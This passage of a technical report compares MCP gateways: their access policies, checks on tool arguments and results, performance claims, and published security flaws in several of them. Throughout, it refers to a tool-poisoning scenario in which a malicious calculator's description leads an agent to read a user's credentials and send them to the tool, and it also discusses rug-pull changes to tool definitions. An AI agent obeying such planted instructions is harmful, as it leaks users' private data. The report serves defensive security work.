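Many agents can also read files and run commands without MCP. An agent that follows the poisoned calculator's instructions might open the user's credentials with a built-in file reader, and agentgateway couldn't intervene until the agent tried to pass them to the calculator. If the agent can reach the internet directly, it could send the credentials out without calling an MCP tool.

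InfoQ's *Securing MCP in Production* argues for enforcing security beyond the gateway, at the earliest point an operator can trust. It proposes four layers of control: safe execution, management infrastructure, outbound trust and semantic integrity. For safe execution, the savings agent could run in a container without credentials, and a firewall could restrict the addresses it can contact. Both measures would limit the damage even if the model followed a malicious tool description that every scanner had missed.

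Some checks can also run inside the agent. Microsoft's toolkit includes a library that can inspect the user's input and the agent's final answer, neither of which has to pass through agentgateway. Posta, however, considers the agent untrusted and prefers to keep the call history and enforce policy in a separate component. An operator who uses both can have the library check what doesn't pass through the gateway, while the gateway still checks MCP calls if something goes wrong inside the agent.

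## How does agentgateway compare with other MCP gateways?

Agentgateway and its main open-source competitors all control access to individual tools. They differ more in where they run, whether they also manage the MCP servers, and how much checking the operator has to build.

Most entries in the table come from the projects' own documentation. Entries for some licences and recent features come from the Agent Security Index, which compares published facts and has no laboratory results. A feature marked "Not established" may still exist.

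| Gateway | Where it runs | Finest unit of access policy | Inspects arguments and results | Detects poisoned or changed definitions without added software | A2A support | Licence and host |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| agentgateway | Single program or Kubernetes | Tool and caller; arguments in current versions | Yes, with CEL or an external service | No | Yes | Apache-2.0; Agentic AI Foundation |
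| Envoy AI Gateway | Kubernetes or single program | Tool, caller and arguments | Arguments; results not established | Not established | Not established | Licence not established; Agentic AI Foundation |
| Red Hat MCP Gateway | Kubernetes, including OpenShift | Tool and caller's role | Tool calls, with NeMo Guardrails; results not established | Not established | Not established | Apache-2.0; Kuadrant |
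| IBM ContextForge | Python package, container or Kubernetes | Tool | Yes, with plugins | Not established | Yes | Apache-2.0; IBM |
| Docker MCP Gateway | Any machine with Docker | Tool | Scans both for secrets; operators can add checks | Not established | Not established | MIT; Docker |
| Microsoft MCP Gateway | Kubernetes | Server or registered tool, by role | Not established | Not established | Not established | MIT; Microsoft |

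### Gateways that also run the servers

Agentgateway can refuse a call to a malicious MCP server, but it doesn't restrict what the server's code does on the machine where it runs. Docker's gateway does, by running the server in a container. According to Docker's *MCP Gateway*, when an agent calls a tool, the gateway finds the right server, starts it in a container if it isn't already running, adds any credentials it needs, and forwards the call.

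The container separates the server from the rest of the machine. Docker limits each server to one processor and 2 GB of memory by default. An operator can also turn on network restrictions and signature checks for server images, the packages from which Docker starts containers.

Suppose a developer downloads the poisoned calculator from the previous section and runs it on a laptop, in a container with no access to the laptop's files. The calculator's code couldn't read the customer's records, but its description could still lead the model to read them with another tool and pass them to the calculator. Docker's gateway scans arguments and results for secrets by default, so it might stop a stolen cloud key, but it might miss ordinary customer records because they may not look like secrets.

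It is unclear whether Docker's gateway would detect a change to the calculator's description. Another developer's copy of Docker's *Securing MCP Servers* describes freezing descriptions when Docker packages a server, but presents this as a possible solution in one passage and as a guarantee in another. Docker's current command-line options include no setting for it.

Docker's gateway suits developers who run other people's MCP servers on their own machines. It lets them group servers into profiles and choose which tools each profile offers, as Docker (2026) shows with GitHub's tools. A company that needs different rules for different users would have to consider Docker's separate enterprise gateway, which authenticates each user and applies policy to every call.

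Docker also offers organisation policies for agents that run in its sandboxes. Docker's *MCP policy reference* includes a rule that allows an agent to approve expenses of up to 500, and another that requires the user to confirm before a tool changes anything. These policies don't filter tool lists, so a model can still read a poisoned description of a tool it isn't allowed to call, whereas agentgateway would remove that tool from the list.

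Microsoft's *MCP Gateway* manages servers across a Kubernetes cluster. The operator registers a container image, and the gateway deploys it, reports its status and routes calls to it. Access depends on roles in Entra ID, Microsoft's login system. If the operator lists no roles for a server, only its creator and administrators can use it. Agentgateway, by contrast, permits everything when there are no authorization rules.

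An operator can also register a single tool and its description with Microsoft's gateway, which uses the registered definition to route calls. If the gateway also gives that definition to the model, the tool's server couldn't change the description by itself, which would block one form of rug pull. Microsoft doesn't present registration as a defence against tool poisoning, so an operator should test that protection before relying on it.

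Microsoft's gateway is a natural choice for a company that already uses Entra ID and wants one system to deploy and protect its servers, but it may not work with older agents. In June 2026, Microsoft's documentation still described sessions tied to one copy of a server, but the Agent Security Index reports that the gateway's current version accepts only clients that use the July 2026 version of MCP. Agentgateway accepts both older and newer clients.

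### Gateways built on Envoy

Envoy AI Gateway is the closest match to agentgateway. It merges the tools of several servers into one list, labels each tool with its server's name and filters the list. Its developers are renaming it Agent Router as it moves to the Agentic AI Foundation, but its documentation still uses the old name.

In agentgateway, a matching deny rule always overrides any allow rule. Envoy AI Gateway's *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Gateway* describes an ordered list in which the first matching rule decides. If a broad allow rule comes before a narrower deny rule in that list, a call that matches both goes through, so the operator has to check the order of the rules as well as their content.

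Unlike agentgateway's MCP authorization rules, Envoy AI Gateway's rules can check a tool's arguments. For example, an operator could allow calls to a `deploy` tool only when its argument specifies the test system.

Version 1.1.0, dated 21 August (Envoy AI Gateway, 2026), also lets operators choose which servers a session can reach, and excludes servers by default. Because the gateway evaluates these rules when the session starts, operators still need authorization rules for individual calls.

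This gateway suits teams that already run Envoy on Kubernetes and want to use the same tools for MCP traffic. Its MCP guide describes support for the June 2025 version of the protocol, so clients that use a newer version are worth testing before adoption.

Red Hat's gateway, which comes from the open-source Kuadrant project, also uses Envoy but leaves access decisions to a separate policy engine. As Red Hat Developer described it in December 2025, the policy engine checks the caller's token and produces a signed list of the tools the caller may use. The gateway verifies the signature and removes all other tools from its reply. When the agent calls a tool, the policy engine checks the caller's permission again.

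In Red Hat's example, each tool is a role in the company's login system, so an administrator can grant access to a tool where they manage access to other company systems, without editing the gateway's rules. Like agentgateway, the policy engine can exchange the caller's token for a narrower one, so a malicious server can't reuse it elsewhere.

Red Hat's MCP gateway makes most sense for companies that already use its OpenShift platform. It applies login rules and rate limits to MCP traffic in the same way as to other traffic. According to the Agent Security Index, the gateway became generally available on 16 October 2026 and can check tool calls with NeMo Guardrails, a separate system for filtering the inputs and outputs of language models.

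### A catalogue of tools

IBM's *ContextForge* is a registry as well as a proxy. Administrators use a web interface to register tools, prompts, resources and agents in its catalogue. ContextForge can also turn existing web services, including those that use gRPC, into MCP tools.

An administrator can bundle selected tools into a virtual server with its own address. The savings agent could connect to a virtual server that offers only `calculate_growth` and `search_documents`. According to IBM Developer, different teams can also have separate workspaces, each with its own tools and permissions.

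This is useful for a company with hundreds of internal services and no central record of which ones agents can use, but it also gives the company more to maintain. IBM's recommended container set-up includes a Redis cache and a PostgreSQL database with more than 55 tables, although a small installation can use a simpler database. Agentgateway, by contrast, can run as one program with a configuration file.

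Solo.io uses agentgateway to control traffic and recommends a separate open-source project, agentregistry, for reviewing and approving tools. A team that already has a list of approved servers may need only agentgateway.

### Built-in checks and external services

ContextForge can check messages with plugins that run inside the gateway or as separate servers, and the project offers more than 40 of them. One plugin described in IBM's *Plugin Framework Specification* masks personal data in a tool's arguments and results, and an operator can limit it to certain tools, users or servers. Configuring such a plugin takes less work than writing an external policy service for agentgateway.

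Agentgateway has an advantage over IBM's ContextForge in handling poisoned tool descriptions, because its guardrail processors can inspect and edit a server's reply to `tools/list`. ContextForge's specification lists points where plugins can check tool calls, prompts and resources, but none specifically for tool lists. A ContextForge plugin might therefore detect stolen data in a call to the calculator without having inspected the instructions that caused the leak.

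ContextForge gives each plugin 30 seconds to finish a check by default, while agentgateway waits indefinitely for an external service unless the operator sets a limit. ContextForge's default mode, `enforce`, blocks a request if the plugin finds a violation or fails. Another mode blocks violations but lets the request continue after a plugin error.

MuleSoft, which makes software for managing company APIs, has built a check for changed tool definitions into its Omni Gateway. MuleSoft's *MCP Schema Validation* introduced the check on 10 August 2026. The gateway stores a trusted set of tools from MuleSoft's catalogue and compares every `tools/list` reply with it.

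Like Posta's signed catalogue, this would catch a rug pull but not a description that was malicious from the start. Agentgateway needs an external service to make the same comparison.

### Do older gateways need add-ons for MCP?

In *The Gateway Built for AI*, Solo.io argues that most API gateways (proxies that companies put in front of their web services) were designed for simple requests and replies, and later added support for MCP and A2A through plugins or extensions. It warns that this creates "security gaps", limits what operators can see and slows traffic down.

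Christian Posta of Solo.io made the argument in more detail after trying to build an MCP gateway with Apigee, Google's API gateway. APIs.io's *Solo.io says Apigee cannot speak MCP, and Google has since shipped it* (2026) recounts the attempt. Apigee could check the caller's token, but its tool for extracting values from a request handled lists and nested arguments poorly. Posta then needed custom JavaScript that reimplemented much of MCP, and he advised readers against this approach.

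Apigee now supports MCP, although Posta wrote in an undated post that it doesn't. Google previewed MCP support in Apigee in December 2025 and released it for Apigee hybrid, the version that companies run in their own clusters, on 14 September 2026. Apigee can generate MCP tools from a description of an existing API.

Google runs MCP traffic through a dedicated component rather than custom scripts, which supports Posta's view that ordinary HTTP policies are a poor fit for the protocol. Google's approach also shows that an established gateway can add such a component without customers having to switch products.

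Envoy now has an MCP filter, separate from Envoy AI Gateway. Envoy's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* explains that this filter reads MCP messages and passes details such as the tool's name to Envoy's existing access rules. An operator can then allow calls to a tool such as `get_weather` by name. In April 2026, the filter was under active development and couldn't yet merge several servers' tools into one list.

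Traefik, another established proxy, also has an extension that checks MCP messages. The extension's rules can combine the content of a request with claims from the caller's token, according to Traefik's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)*.

Several older gateways handle MCP through extensions, as Solo.io says, but their controls aren't necessarily weaker. Envoy and Traefik can base access rules on the contents of an MCP message, and MuleSoft's gateway has a check for changed tools that agentgateway lacks. An operator should compare specific controls rather than rule out a gateway because it predates MCP.

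### Solo.io's performance figures

Solo.io publishes a comparison between agentgateway and a gateway that it doesn't name:

| Measure | Agentgateway | Unnamed gateway |
|---|---|---|
| Requests per second | 165,000 | 4,600 |
| Memory | 30 MB | 9 GB |
| Latency | 0.09 ms | 11 ms |

Solo.io calls these results independent and credits them to a project named gateway-api-bench. *The Gateway Built for AI* doesn't specify the hardware, request type or active policies, so the figures don't show how quickly agentgateway checks an MCP call against a realistic set of rules.

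Elsewhere on the page, Solo.io says the throughput advantage is over "interpreted alternatives", meaning gateways written in languages such as Python. The result is weak evidence of how agentgateway compares with Envoy, which is written in C++.

The difference in latency may also matter less than it appears. If an agent makes 20 calls one after another, the slower gateway would add 0.22 seconds and agentgateway about 0.002 seconds. A language model can easily take longer than 0.22 seconds to write one reply. Memory and throughput matter more when many agents share a gateway.

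### Security flaws in the gateways

A gateway holds credentials and connects to sensitive systems, so a flaw in its code can expose everything behind it. One such flaw affected four gateways that let agents call ordinary web services through MCP. These gateways place the arguments of a tool call in the path, query string or headers of a web request.

Guan describes earlier research by a developer known as spacewander, who tested Higress, agentgateway, LiteLLM and Unla. In all four, a tool's arguments could change parts of the web request outside their intended fields. For example, a value meant to identify one customer could alter the rest of the URL path. The gateway might then approve one operation and send the service a request for another.

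The four projects used different programming languages, and agentgateway's use of Rust didn't prevent the error. The gateways inserted text into a request without handling special characters safely. NVD's *CVE-2026-29791 Detail* (2026), the entry for agentgateway in the US government's vulnerability database, gives the same cause.

Version 0.12.0 of agentgateway fixed the flaw. It encodes special characters in paths and query strings so that the service treats them as ordinary text. It also accepts only headers that the service's API description lists, and prevents arguments from replacing existing or protected headers. ContextForge and Apigee also turn web services into MCP tools, but they weren't among the four gateways in the study.

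Docker's flaw, CVE-2026-55887, undermined the isolation that is the main reason to choose its gateway. Each container image can carry a label describing the MCP server inside it. The gateway did not properly check this label before using it to build the command that starts the container. According to GitLab's *CVE-2026-55887* (2026), a malicious image's label could give it access to the host's files and let it run code outside the container, but only if the user or their catalogue referred to that image.

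The flaw affected versions from 0.21.0 until the fix in 0.42.2. The gateway now takes only descriptive information from the label and ignores settings that control how the container runs, according to a notice relayed by CERT-RENATER. Zero Day Initiative's *Docker MCP Plugin OCI Image Label Parsing Argument Injection Remote Code Execution* (2026) credits Jabr Al-Otaibi with the discovery and records that Docker received the report on 20 May 2026.

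According to IBM's *Security Bulletin*, a flaw in ContextForge's A2A support let a user with few privileges make the gateway send requests to internal systems and return the replies. ContextForge prevented the destination's network address from changing after the security check for other outgoing connections, but not for A2A calls.

The Agent Security Index reports that agentgateway 1.7.0 now stops dynamic backends from reaching the gateway's own machine or the internal addresses where cloud providers publish information about a server. Those internal addresses can supply credentials, so a gateway that forwards requests to them could give an attacker access to far more than one MCP tool.
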